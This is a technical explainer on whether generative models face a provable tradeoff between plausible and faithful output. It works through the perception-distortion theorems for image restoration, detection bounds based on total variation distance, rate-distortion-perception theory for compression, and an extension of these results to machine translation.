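# Is there a provable tradeoff between plausible and faithful output in generative models?

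## What plausible, faithful and provable mean here

A generative model is a statistical model fitted to a large collection of examples and used to generate new text, images or sound that tends to resemble them. Language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text. Their sentences nearly always read well, but some are hallucinations, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent, grammatical text that is inaccurate or lacks support in outside evidence.

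In November 2025, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The expected answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three replies had the form of a correct answer, and two fitted the letters.

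Better engineering might remove such failures, or a mathematical limit might make some of them unavoidable. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved such a limit for images in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They showed that a system for restoring damaged pictures generally cannot be as accurate as possible and also produce pictures that nobody can tell from real ones. Whether a similar limit holds for translations, summaries, answers and written-out reasoning depends a good deal on what "plausible" and "faithful" mean, and researchers use each word in at least three ways.

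### Three senses of "plausible"

Distributional realism is how hard it is to tell a system's outputs, taken as a whole, from real or human-made ones. Blau and Michaeli call this the perceptual quality of restored images, and it involves no comparison with the original picture. A program that ignored the damaged photograph and returned a random real one would be perfectly realistic and almost always wrong. The text equivalent is a summarizer that answers every article with a human-written summary of a different article.

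Likelihood under a language model is the probability the model assigns to a single text. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains as roughly how unexpected the words are under the model, so predictable prose has low perplexity. Output can easily be likely without being realistic. Suppose people answer a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. A system that always answers "yes" gives the likeliest answer every time, but anyone who sees a few dozen of its answers will notice that it doesn't answer as people do.

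People can write predictable prose too. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, which made the wording less predictable, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine-written text.

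The third sense, judged plausibility, is how convincing a single output seems to a reader or rater. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Tone alone can raise judged plausibility. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people were more inclined to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong.

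*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) measures how far raters' judgments can drift from realism. Crowdworkers rated how typical each of 100 human and 100 machine sentences sounded, with twenty ratings per sentence. A simple classifier was then used to tell the two sources apart, first from the ratings alone and then from the ratings together with the probability the model gave each sentence. In a test on news headlines, the system's sampling temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7, which shifts the output toward the model's most probable words. The classifier's error using ratings alone rose from 29% to 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the probabilities added, its error fell from about 27% to 13%. The new headlines seemed more human to raters but were much easier to detect with the added probabilities,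 because the system had largely stopped producing the rarer headlines that people also write.

### Three senses of "faithful"

Source faithfulness means that the output says only what the given source supports. Factual accuracy means that the output is true of the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of output that is accurate but not faithful. A BBC article reported that the Conservatives had picked Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. The journalist's own summary and one of the machine summaries added the year of the election, 2016, which is correct but does not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they improve the summary and keep it factual, but they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on this. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it accurately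 repeats a mistake in its source.

Some claims are factually wrong regardless of what source document the model is given. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in London. The three answers about PGGB are also errors of this kind.

An explanation or reasoning text has process faithfulness if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, supplies the reasons. The reasons will tend to sound good, but nothing guarantees that they played any part in the decision. A judge who reads such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could be badly misled, even if every statement in it about the defendant is true. Researchers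 can't observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers also confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the reasoning process.

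Plausible and faithful each have three senses, which makes nine possible conflicts. A theorem about one of them leaves the other eight open unless a further premise connects them. The mathematical work on hallucination shows how much a result can depend on a definition. In an influential framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the distribution of training documents can produce. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates, in this sense, exactly when it states something absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true.

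*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects truth with support in the training data by assuming that the data contain no errors. A false statement then cannot have support in the data, so any lower bound on the rate of falsehoods is also a lower bound on the rate of unsupported statements. This does not follow for ordinary training data, which contain errors. "Plausible" also has a technical meaning in the paper, but it only labels the set of candidate texts, valid and erroneous, from which the model draws.

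### Distance between distributions, and detection

Mathematically, a system is a conditional distribution. For each input x, such as an article, Q(y|x) is the probability that the system produces the output y. A system that always gives the same summary of an article puts probability 1 on that summary. Similarly, R(y|x) is the probability that a writer from some population would produce y. Schnell stresses that no single distribution of human writing exists, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam write very differently. Realism is therefore always relative to a stated population's R.

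Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a fixed input it equals

TV(Q,R) = ½ Σ |Q(y) − R(y)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. To see why, take the event that the output is one to which Q gives more probability than R does. No other event has a larger gap. Both distributions sum to 1, so Q's excess on those outputs equals its shortfall on the rest, and each is half of the total difference. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no output in common.

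This number also fixes how well anyone can tell the two sources apart. Toss a fair coin to decide whether an output comes from Q or from R, and show it to a detector that knows both distributions. The best it can do is to name whichever source gives that output the higher probability. It is then wrong whenever the less likely source was the true one, which for a given y contributes ½ min{Q(y), R(y)} to the error. Summed over all outputs the error is ½(1 − TV), so the best detector is right with probability

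½ + ½ TV(Q,R).

The system that always answers "yes" has a distance of 0.4 from the human answers, and the best detector is right 70% of the time after a single answer.

The result depends on what the detector is given. Blau and Michaeli give it only the restored picture, while Hashimoto and colleagues also give it the input, and the relevant distance is then the average of TV(Q(·|x), R(·|x)) over inputs. The summarizer that returns summaries of other articles can be undetectable from its output alone, but a detector that also has the input will almost always catch it. Extra evidence never makes an ideal detector less accurate. Schnell makes the same point about length, noting that the best possible detector does at least as well on a whole essay as on its first paragraph, though its error may not shrink to zero.

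### What a proof of conflict has to show

A proof covers every possible system, including those nobody has built, which measurements on existing systems cannot do. Changing one setting on one model, the headline writer above, raised its ratings and reduced its variety, but a better model might have had both higher ratings and more variety.

The usual picture of a conflict is a frontier, the set of best attainable pairs, where one quality can rise only if the other falls. To draw it, we choose a measure of unfaithfulness and, for each permitted level b, define f(b) as the smallest distance from R that any system can reach while staying at or below b. This curve never rises as b grows, since every system that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. That alone doesn't prove a tradeoff, because it holds for any two qualities, including two that never conflict, for which the curve is flat.

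A program that converts American dates to the international format can produce the same output as a careful clerk, because each date has only one correct conversion. Its output then has no errors and no detector can tell it from the clerk's, so f is zero everywhere and the frontier shrinks to a point.

A real tradeoff requires that no system is both the most plausible and the most faithful. Let b* be the lowest unfaithfulness that any system can reach. The tradeoff is real if f(b*) is larger than the smallest distance from R that a system could reach with no limit on its unfaithfulness.

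### Two elementary facts

Two consequences of the definition of total variation distance already go some way. Both are elementary, and neither involves anything peculiar to language models.

Let R be the plausible target, the distribution that a perfectly realistic system would match, and let T be the faithful target. For any system Q and any output y, the gap between R(y) and T(y) is at most the gap between R(y) and Q(y) plus the gap between Q(y) and T(y). Summing over outputs and halving gives the triangle inequality:

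TV(Q,R) + TV(Q,T) ≥ TV(R,T).

If R and T differ, the right-hand side is positive and no system can match both, so the conflict passes the test. A system that draws from T with probability λ and from R otherwise is at distance λ·TV(R,T) from R and (1 − λ)·TV(R,T) from T. These distances add up to the bound for every λ, so the frontier is a straight line.

The weak point is the assumption that faithfulness has a single target distribution. An article has many faithful summaries, and a system can choose among them with its own probabilities without being less faithful. More often, faithfulness only requires that some bad event be rare. The second fact is more useful in that case. For any event E, the rates of E under Q and R differ by at most TV(Q,R), because TV is defined as the largest such difference.

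Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of human summaries and 5% of a system's summaries contain a claim the article does not support. The distance between the two is then at least 0.25, and the best detector that sees both article and summary is right at least 62.5% of the time. A detector can reach 62.5% by labeling a summary human if it contains an unsupported claim and machine-made otherwise, since it is then right about 30% of the human summaries and 95% of the machine ones. If it gets ten independent summaries from the same source and answers "human" when at least two contain an unsupported claim, it is right about 88% of the time. A detector without the articles may do worse, because it may not be able to tell from a summary alone which claims lack support.

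No system can get below 0.25 while keeping the 5% rate, but one can reach exactly 0.25 by imitating people in every respect except how often it adds unsupported claims. A system that never added any would be at least 0.30 from R. The conflict arises because the human text has a 30% rate of unsupported claims. If the writers behind R never made any, a system that matched R would be best on both counts. The choice of R is also partly open. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference distribution can come from experts instead of people in general.

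## The proof for image restoration

An original picture X is drawn from p_X, the distribution of natural images. Noise, blur or shrinking turns it into a degraded picture Y, and a restoration algorithm uses Y to produce an estimate X̂ of the original. Blau and Michaeli allow the algorithm to be random, so it may return different estimates for the same Y. The algorithm uses no information about X beyond Y, so X and X̂ are independent given Y.

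Two numbers describe the algorithm. Distortion is the average difference E[Δ(X, X̂)] between an original and its estimate, where Δ is any nonnegative measure that is zero when the two pictures are the same. The distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distributions of originals and estimates measures realism, with lower values meaning more realistic output. Here d can be total variation distance or almost any other measure that is zero only for identical distributions.

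The proof assumes that Y does not determine X. For example, many sharp photographs can shrink to the same thumbnail, so no algorithm can recover the right one every time.

### Why accurate restorations look wrong

Squared error is the most common measure of distortion. The estimate that minimizes it is the posterior mean, the average of all the originals that could have produced Y, weighted by their probability given Y. Any other estimate has a higher expected error, by an amount equal to its squared distance from that average. But an average of real pictures is usually not a real picture. If an edge could lie in several places, the average has a soft ramp instead of an edge, which is why restorations with low squared error tend to look blurry.

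Blau and Michaeli illustrate this with a "picture" that is a single number, −1, 0 or 1, to which Gaussian noise of variance 1 is added. Suppose these values have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. If the noisy reading is 0.5, the posterior mean is about 0.34, a value that no original has.

An algorithm can avoid averaging by returning the most probable original. This minimizes the 0-1 distortion, which is 0 if the estimate is exactly right and 1 otherwise. Every output is then a possible original, but the outputs don't occur in the same proportions as the originals. With the probabilities above, the most probable original is 1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one, so the algorithm never returns 0. Its outputs are half −1 and half 1, at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the originals.

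The same thing happens with images. Blau and Michaeli mixed 54,000 handwritten digits with 5,400 blank pictures, added noise, and restored each picture using either the posterior mean or the most probable original. The posterior mean gave blurry digits. The most probable original was more often a blank as the noise increased. Because all the blanks are identical, the blank image has a prior probability of 1 in 11, while each digit image has a prior probability of 1 in 59,400. When the noise hides nearly everything, a blank is therefore the best single guess, even though ten originals in eleven are digits.

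### The four theorems

A distortion measure can reward realistic output automatically in one setting but not in another. If the originals are −1 and 1 with equal probability, picking the more probable value returns each half the time, matching the originals. If the mix changes to 60% and 40%, the same rule returns the more common value 61.6% of the time instead of 60%.

Theorem 1 generalizes this. Blau and Michaeli call a distortion measure stably distribution preserving if minimizing it gives p_X̂ = p_X both in the given setting and after every small change to it. They prove that no measure has this property when Y does not determine X and only one estimator minimizes the distortion.

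The proof is by contradiction. For each Y, the best estimate depends only on the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the possible originals given that Y, and not on how often that Y occurs. If the frequencies of the Ys change while the posteriors stay the same, the distributions of originals and estimates both shift. They can stay equal under every such change only if, for each Y, the estimates have the same distribution as the possible originals. The best estimator would therefore have to be posterior sampling, which returns each possible original with its probability given Y. But an estimator with the least distortion returns only pictures that tie for the lowest expected distortion. If it returns all the possible originals, they must all tie, and an estimator that returned only some of them would do equally well. The best estimator would then not be unique, which contradicts the assumption.

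The theorem doesn't say how large the mismatch is. In the 60–40 example it is only 1.6 percentage points.

Theorem 2 covers the case in which several estimators tie for the least distortion. Ties are common when the measure compares pictures by features extracted by a neural network, because different pictures can have the same features. At least one of the tied estimators has the wrong output distribution. To prove this, Blau and Michaeli divide the tied pictures into two groups and build one optimal estimator that avoids the first group and another that avoids the second. These estimators have different output distributions, so they can't both match p_X.

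This result is weaker because one of the tied estimators may still be perfectly realistic. Suppose Y is a black-and-white copy of a color photograph and Δ compares only brightness. Every coloring that keeps the brightness has zero distortion. Posterior sampling is one way to choose among these colorings, and its output is also perfectly realistic, so there is no tradeoff even though Y has lost the colors.

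Theorem 3 describes the whole frontier P(D), the smallest distance from p_X that any estimator can reach with distortion of at most D. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, which is true of any such frontier, and that it is convex whenever d is convex in its second argument, as total variation distance is. Convexity follows from tossing a coin to choose between the best estimators at two distortion levels. The mixture's distortion is the average of their distortions, and its distance from p_X is at most the average of their distances.

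Theorems 1 and 2 show why the most accurate estimator generally isn't realistic. Theorem 3 shows that the curve is convex and never rises. This is also true of a flat line, so Theorem 3 doesn't prove the tradeoff by itself, although people often cite it as the tradeoff. It does show that if the curve falls, it falls most steeply at the accurate end, where the last small gains in accuracy reduce realism the most.

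Theorem 4 bounds how much perfect realism increases squared error. If D_min is the least possible squared error and D_max is the least possible with perfect realism, then D_max ≤ 2·D_min. Posterior sampling achieves 2·D_min with perfect realism. Its outputs, averaged over all Ys, have the distribution p_X, so it is perfectly realistic. Given Y, the original and the estimate are independent draws from the same distribution. Each has an expected squared distance of D_min from their common mean, so, because they are independent, the expected squared distance between them is 2·D_min. On the logarithmic scale that engineers use for image quality, this doubling is a loss of about 3 decibels.

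### The exact price in a Gaussian example

The factor of two is an upper limit, and the actual increase in distortion is often smaller. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact increase when distortion is measured by squared error and realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

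Let X* be the posterior mean, D* its squared error and P* the Wasserstein-2 distance between its distribution and p_X. The least squared error for an estimator within distance P of p_X is

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))².

The derivation has three steps. First, the error of any estimator splits into two parts,

E‖X − X̂‖² = D* + E‖X* − X̂‖²,

because X − X* averages to zero for every Y, and X̂ has no information about X beyond Y. Second, for a given output distribution, the smallest possible value of the last term is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of X* and X̂, by the definition of that distance. Third, the triangle inequality applies. The distributions of X* and X are P* apart and X̂ is within P of X, so X̂ is at least P* − P from X*.

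A weighted average of two estimators reaches this bound. If X̂₀ is the most accurate of the perfectly realistic estimators, the best estimator at distance P is (1 − P/P*)·X̂₀ + (P/P*)·X*.

Let X be a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be X plus independent Gaussian noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean of X given Y is Y/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5. Y has variance 2, so Y/2 has variance 0.5, and the estimates cluster more closely around zero than the originals do. A detector given both distributions can tell a single estimate from an original with about 58% accuracy.

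For two Gaussians with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations. Here P* = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293, and with P = 0 the formula gives 0.5 + 0.293² ≈ 0.586. The estimator Y/√2 attains this value by stretching the estimates until their variance is 1.

| Estimator | Rule | Output variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
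| Best with perfect realism | Y/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Posterior sampling | Y/2 plus new noise of variance 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Random original | ignores Y | 1 | 2.0 |

Requiring perfect realism raises the lowest achievable error by 17% here, while posterior sampling gives twice the error achievable without that requirement. Going halfway, to P = P*/2, raises the lowest achievable error much less, to 0.521.

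The best estimator, Y/√2, and posterior sampling both produce perfectly realistic output if the detector has only the output. A detector that also has Y can immediately identify the estimator's output, because it is always exactly Y/√2, while the real originals behind a given Y vary. Only posterior sampling passes this stricter test. Perfect realism therefore adds 0.086 to the error if the detector has only the output and 0.5 if it also has the input.

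Freirich and colleagues also worked out when posterior sampling has the lowest squared error of any perfectly realistic estimator if the stricter test is not applied. In the case they analyze, this happens if Y reveals some components of the picture exactly and nothing about the others. They consider this unlikely in practice, so most samplers could reduce their squared error without becoming less realistic.

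The averaging rule requires taking a weighted average of two outputs, which makes sense for pixels but not for every kind of data. *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (Freirich, Weinberger and Meir, 2024) covers the case where X and Y can each take only finitely many values. The distortion can be any table of penalties, and the realism measure can be total variation distance. Finding the best estimator then becomes a linear program, and the frontier consists of straight segments.

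Suppose there are two possible originals, A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and Y carries no information about which is correct. Always returning A is wrong 40% of the time, and the outputs are at total variation distance P = 0.4 from the originals. Returning A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise is perfectly realistic (P = 0) but wrong 48% of the time. For P between 0 and 0.4, the lowest possible error rate is 0.48 − 0.2P. The tradeoff therefore doesn't depend on images being continuous or on blur.

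### Tests on real algorithms

The theorems are about ideal estimators, so Blau and Michaeli tested how close trained networks come to them by using a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the noisy digits. A GAN trains one network to produce pictures and a second to tell them from real ones. They trained the first network to minimize squared error plus λ times a penalty for output that the second could distinguish from real pictures. With λ = 0 only accuracy counts, and raising λ gives realism more weight.

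As λ rose from 0 to 0.3, the restored digits went from blurry to sharp and their distance from real digits shrank, but their squared error grew. One network had the same squared error as picking the most probable original, but its output was far more realistic. Its output was also nearly as realistic as a random picture from the dataset, with a much lower error. An algorithm that isn't yet near the frontier can therefore become more realistic with little or no increase in error.

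Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 algorithms for super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small picture and filling in the missing detail. Each algorithm enlarged photographs from a standard test set by a factor of four. They measured distortion in six ways, from squared error to the difference between neural-network features. They measured realism with NIQE, a score of how far a picture's statistics depart from those of natural photographs.

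In all six plots, no algorithm fell in the corner for low distortion and high realism. Among the algorithms nearest that corner, the more accurate ones were less realistic. Farther away, some algorithms were worse than others in both accuracy and realism. The pattern also appeared with three other realism scores, and it was weaker for distortion measures that better capture the content of a picture. The most realistic algorithms had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or about twice the squared error.

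The corner of the plots that none of the 16 algorithms reached could be empty just because nobody had yet built a better algorithm. The theorems show that some such region must stay empty when the least-distortion estimator isn't realistic, but they don't show where its edge lies in these plots. The plots also use NIQE, which is only a substitute for the distance between distributions.

Freirich and colleagues estimated the tradeoff curve for squared error, using 12 algorithms on the same photographs. They used EDSR, the network with the lowest error, to approximate the posterior mean and drew the curve from their formula. None of the 12 algorithms fell below it. They also averaged the outputs of EDSR and ESRGAN, a network trained for realism, in different proportions. These averages came closer to the curve than the other algorithms did. One average had nearly the same root-mean-square error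 as a version of SRGAN, 18.15 against 18.09, and was more realistic.

The curve's position depends on EDSR, though, and a network with a lower error would move it. The distance in the test is also just a lower bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance, because it uses only the means and covariances of small image patches.

### Uncertainty and invented detail

Squared error doesn't distinguish between a slight blur everywhere and a sharp detail that was never there. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) therefore measure the spread of the error X̂ − X, instead of its size, using entropy power. The entropy power of a random quantity is the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of X given Y, written N(X|Y). It measures how uncertain the original image remains given the degraded one, regardless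 of the restoration algorithm.

The proof uses the stricter notion of realism, in which the detector also has the degraded picture. Perfect realism then means posterior sampling, so for each degraded picture Y, the original and the estimate are independent draws from the same distribution. The entropy power inequality implies that the entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. The error therefore has an entropy power of at least 2·N(X|Y), twice the inherent uncertainty. In the Gaussian example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5 and posterior sampling brings the total to 1.0.

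Cohen and colleagues extend the bound to imperfect realism. If P is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the real and restored pictures given Y, the uncertainty is at least η(P)·N(X|Y), where

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

and d is the number of dimensions, such as pixels. The factor η is 2 at P = 0 and approaches 1 as P grows. At P = 0.1 it is about 1.40 in one dimension and 1.91 in a hundred. They conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for larger pictures. But P is a total for the whole picture, so the same value spread over a hundred dimensions is a much stricter requirement on each one.

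The experiments covered super-resolution algorithms on standard photographs and inpainting, or filling in a missing part of a picture, with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. No algorithm combined low uncertainty with high realism, and those with higher uncertainty usually had higher distortion too.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Entropy is hard to estimate for whole pictures, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. The exact quantity is the spread of the error for a fixed Y. An algorithm without randomness returns one fixed picture for each Y, and subtracting a fixed picture from X doesn't change its spread. The exact uncertainty of every such algorithm therefore equals the inherent uncertainty, even if the algorithm returns the same picture for every input. EDSR and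 several of the other networks in the comparison work without randomness, so the plotted differences among them must come from using the upper bound.

The same property makes entropy power an imperfect measure of hallucination, because an algorithm could add the same false tumor to every scan without raising the entropy power.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination more directly, as the transfer of a false detail to a picture that lacks it. It assumes no probability distribution. For a given Y, it considers all the realistic originals that could have produced Y within the permitted noise. If two of these differ by a small lesion, the measurement can't show which is correct, and an algorithm that correctly restores the lesion for one patient may add it to another patient's scan.

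Iagaru and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurement, it can't add a false detail larger than the greatest difference between two originals that could have produced the same measurement. They also prove that sufficiently small false details are inevitable for algorithms that react too little to noise, and for consistent algorithms whose outputs for a given measurement are too similar. They give a method for estimating how small any algorithm could make its hallucinations on a given input, and they tried their approach on brain scans and satellite pictures.

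The paper also cites a hospital study of an AI method for faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% had artifacts that the standard scans did not. In two patients, the artifacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images confirmed that there were no lesions.

### Compression and control over the frontier

In compression, an engineer chooses what Y contains, whereas in restoration it depends on nature or a camera. The number of bits therefore becomes a third quantity in the tradeoff. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris, 2026) explains that the central function, R(D, P), is the fewest bits of information the reconstruction must carry about the original if the distortion is at most D and the distance between the two distributions is at most P. Without the limit on that distance, this is the rate-distortion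 function that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1950s.

The Gaussian example has a close counterpart in compression. If a long sequence of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 is compressed to half a bit per number, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.5. It rises to 0.586 if each reconstructed number must have the right distribution, according to a formula in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026). If the whole reconstructed sequence must have the right distribution, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, the error is exactly 1, twice the minimum.

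The doubling arises because a limited number of bits can specify only a limited number of sequences, far too few to imitate the source. The decoder has to add variety that the encoder can't take into account. If the encoder and decoder share a long enough list of random numbers, they can vary the set of available sequences together, and the encoder can still choose a close one. The error then returns to 0.586. Stavrou and colleagues note that an unlimited shared list is an idealization, since real systems have to use finite seeds or send the random numbers.

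A realism requirement also changes which details are worth storing. Chen and Khisti explain that a code built only for low squared error gives no bits to low-energy components, which often carry fine texture. Once the realism requirement takes effect, every component gets some bits. They report that in video, requiring each frame to fit realistically with all the earlier ones makes motion more consistent but lets errors persist from frame to frame. Requiring only that each frame look realistic by itself leaves more freedom to correct those errors.

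Much of the work from 2026 assumes the frontier exists and tries to reach any chosen point on it with a single system. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) train one network with an adjustable setting that moves its output from the posterior mean toward perfect realism. They prove that the output follows the optimal curve exactly when the originals are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. With unequal variances, only the two ends of the output's path are guaranteed to be optimal. Their experiments on photographs of faces and animals showed similar behavior, but they have no guarantee for such images.

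*Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein formula to move along the frontier with diffusion models. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) does something similar for compression. It notes that some optimality results for restoration, including the Gaussian formulas for pictures with many components, do not carry over directly when bits are limited.

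The theory of the frontier has also advanced, but it has not removed the conflict. *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) splits the error of a perfectly realistic reconstruction into the error of the compressed description and the error added by moving its distribution to that of the source, as in the Wasserstein formula. Chen and Khisti report that Gaussian data are the worst case for a given variance and number of bits. At half a bit per number, the error therefore need not exceed 0.586 for any source with variance 1, provided that only the individual numbers must have the right distribution.

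### What the proof depends on

The tradeoff arises only if the degradation destroys information that affects the distortion measure. When no information is lost, as in converting dates, accuracy and realism never conflict. The black-and-white photograph had lost its colors, but the distortion measure compared only brightness, so the algorithm could add realistic colors without increasing the distortion.

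Realism in these theorems is a property of the whole output distribution. The restored digits were unrealistic only because too many were blank. Each blank was a genuine picture from the dataset, so nobody shown just one could have objected to it. The theorems therefore don't limit the judged plausibility of individual outputs, since an algorithm can be as accurate as possible under 0-1 distortion and still produce only convincing pictures.

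The factor of two applies to squared error. The triangle inequality gives the same limit for any distortion measure that is itself a distance, since the original and a posterior sample are each, on average, D_min from the best estimate. The limit can fail for asymmetric measures. Suppose one satellite picture in a hundred contains a ship, the degraded version shows no trace of it, and missing a ship counts as a distortion of 1 while adding a false one counts as 100. Never drawing a ship gives an average distortion of 0.01 per picture. Perfectly realistic output must include ships in 1% of pictures, nearly always the wrong ones, so its average distortion is about 1.0, which is 100 times as high.

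## Carrying the proof to text: translation

Translation has the same structure as image restoration if the source text replaces the degraded picture and a human reference translation replaces the original. The system has to come close to a reference it can't see, and the source text allows several translations, because two good translators seldom choose the same words. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use this parallel in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* to extend Blau and Michaeli's theory to translation. They conclude that accuracy and naturalness conflict in virtually every practical case, so no single score can describe a translation system.

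### Accuracy and naturalness as numbers

A measure Δ(x, r, y) compares a candidate translation y with the source x and a reference translation r. Accuracy is the negative of its average,

A(Q) = −E[Δ(x, r, y)],

where the pair (x, r) comes from human translation and y comes from the system Q. Flamich and colleagues ask only that Δ have a lowest value and reach it when the candidate means the same as the reference. This covers nearly every automatic score in use. BLEU and chrF count the word sequences and character sequences that a candidate shares with the reference. Comet and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings from the source, the reference and the candidate. Quality-estimation scores use the source and the candidate only.

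Naturalness is a property of the whole system. Let Q̄ be the distribution of its translations over all source texts, and let R be a distribution of text written in the target language. Then

N(Q) = −D(Q̄, R),

where D is a distance between distributions, such as total variation distance. This is distributional realism for a detector that has the translations but not the sources.

For R, Flamich and colleagues prefer text originally written in the target language to human translations, which often contain "translationese", traces of the source language that make a text recognizable as a translation. They leave the final choice to the practitioner, who may want to match R to a domain or remove insults from it.

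The frontier A(N) is the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Flamich and colleagues prove that A(N) never rises as N grows, and that it is concave if D is convex in its first argument. Both proofs follow Blau and Michaeli's proofs for images.

### Where the conflict comes from

As with images, such a curve could still be flat, so the theorem alone doesn't show that accuracy and naturalness conflict. The same limitation applies to a theorem in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019), in which Liu, Zhang and Xiong studied restored pictures that a classifier then has to label. They proved that the classifier's lowest error rate never rises as the limits on distortion and realism loosen, because looser limits admit more algorithms. They concluded that distortion, realism and classification error can't all be at their best together,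 but this doesn't follow from the theorem, which would also hold if all three could.

Flamich and colleagues give a separate argument for the conflict. Let Q* be the most accurate system under some measure Δ. It is perfectly natural only if its output distribution Q̄* is identical to R. A practitioner could guarantee this by defining R as Q̄*, but then German translated from English and German translated from Japanese would have to meet different standards of naturalness, which they call absurd. If R has to be independent of the source language, it would match Q̄* only by coincidence, which they consider "exceedingly unlikely".

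The argument makes a conflict very likely if only one system is the most accurate. But the mismatch between that system's output and the corpus may have little to do with how natural the sentences are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the English source texts are about baseball but only 1% of the German corpus is. A perfect translator's output is then at least 0.19 from the corpus in total variation distance, even if every sentence is flawless German. To count as perfectly natural, the system would have to mistranslate at least 19% of the texts. This is a real conflict under the definitions, but few readers would say that the baseball translations sound unnatural.

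A practitioner could avoid this by choosing German texts on the same subjects as the English ones. Flamich and colleagues allow R to fit a domain, but the more closely R follows the source texts, the weaker the independence their argument relies on. Their principle is convincing for grammar and word choice but less so for subject matter, because people write about different things in different languages.

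Ties in accuracy could also limit the tradeoff. If Δ gives the same best score to every wording that preserves the meaning, as the definition suggests, many systems are equally accurate. One of them might choose its wordings in the proportions found in R, just as an algorithm could choose realistic colors for the black-and-white photograph. Accuracy and naturalness would then conflict only where the meaning can't be expressed naturally or where the subject matter differs.

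Flamich and colleagues also prove a result that uses human translations as the standard. If the source text allows more than one human translation, no accuracy measure is stably distribution preserving, meaning that, as in Blau and Michaeli's first theorem, none guarantees a match with the human distribution that survives every small change in the mix of texts. The result does not assume independence, but it leaves open whether the conflict occurs for a given mix of texts and how large it is. It also does not rule out a perfectly natural system among several that tie for the highest accuracy.

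### The female teacher

Flamich and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics raise the same difficulty, since English would need awkward paraphrases to express the social relation between the speakers.

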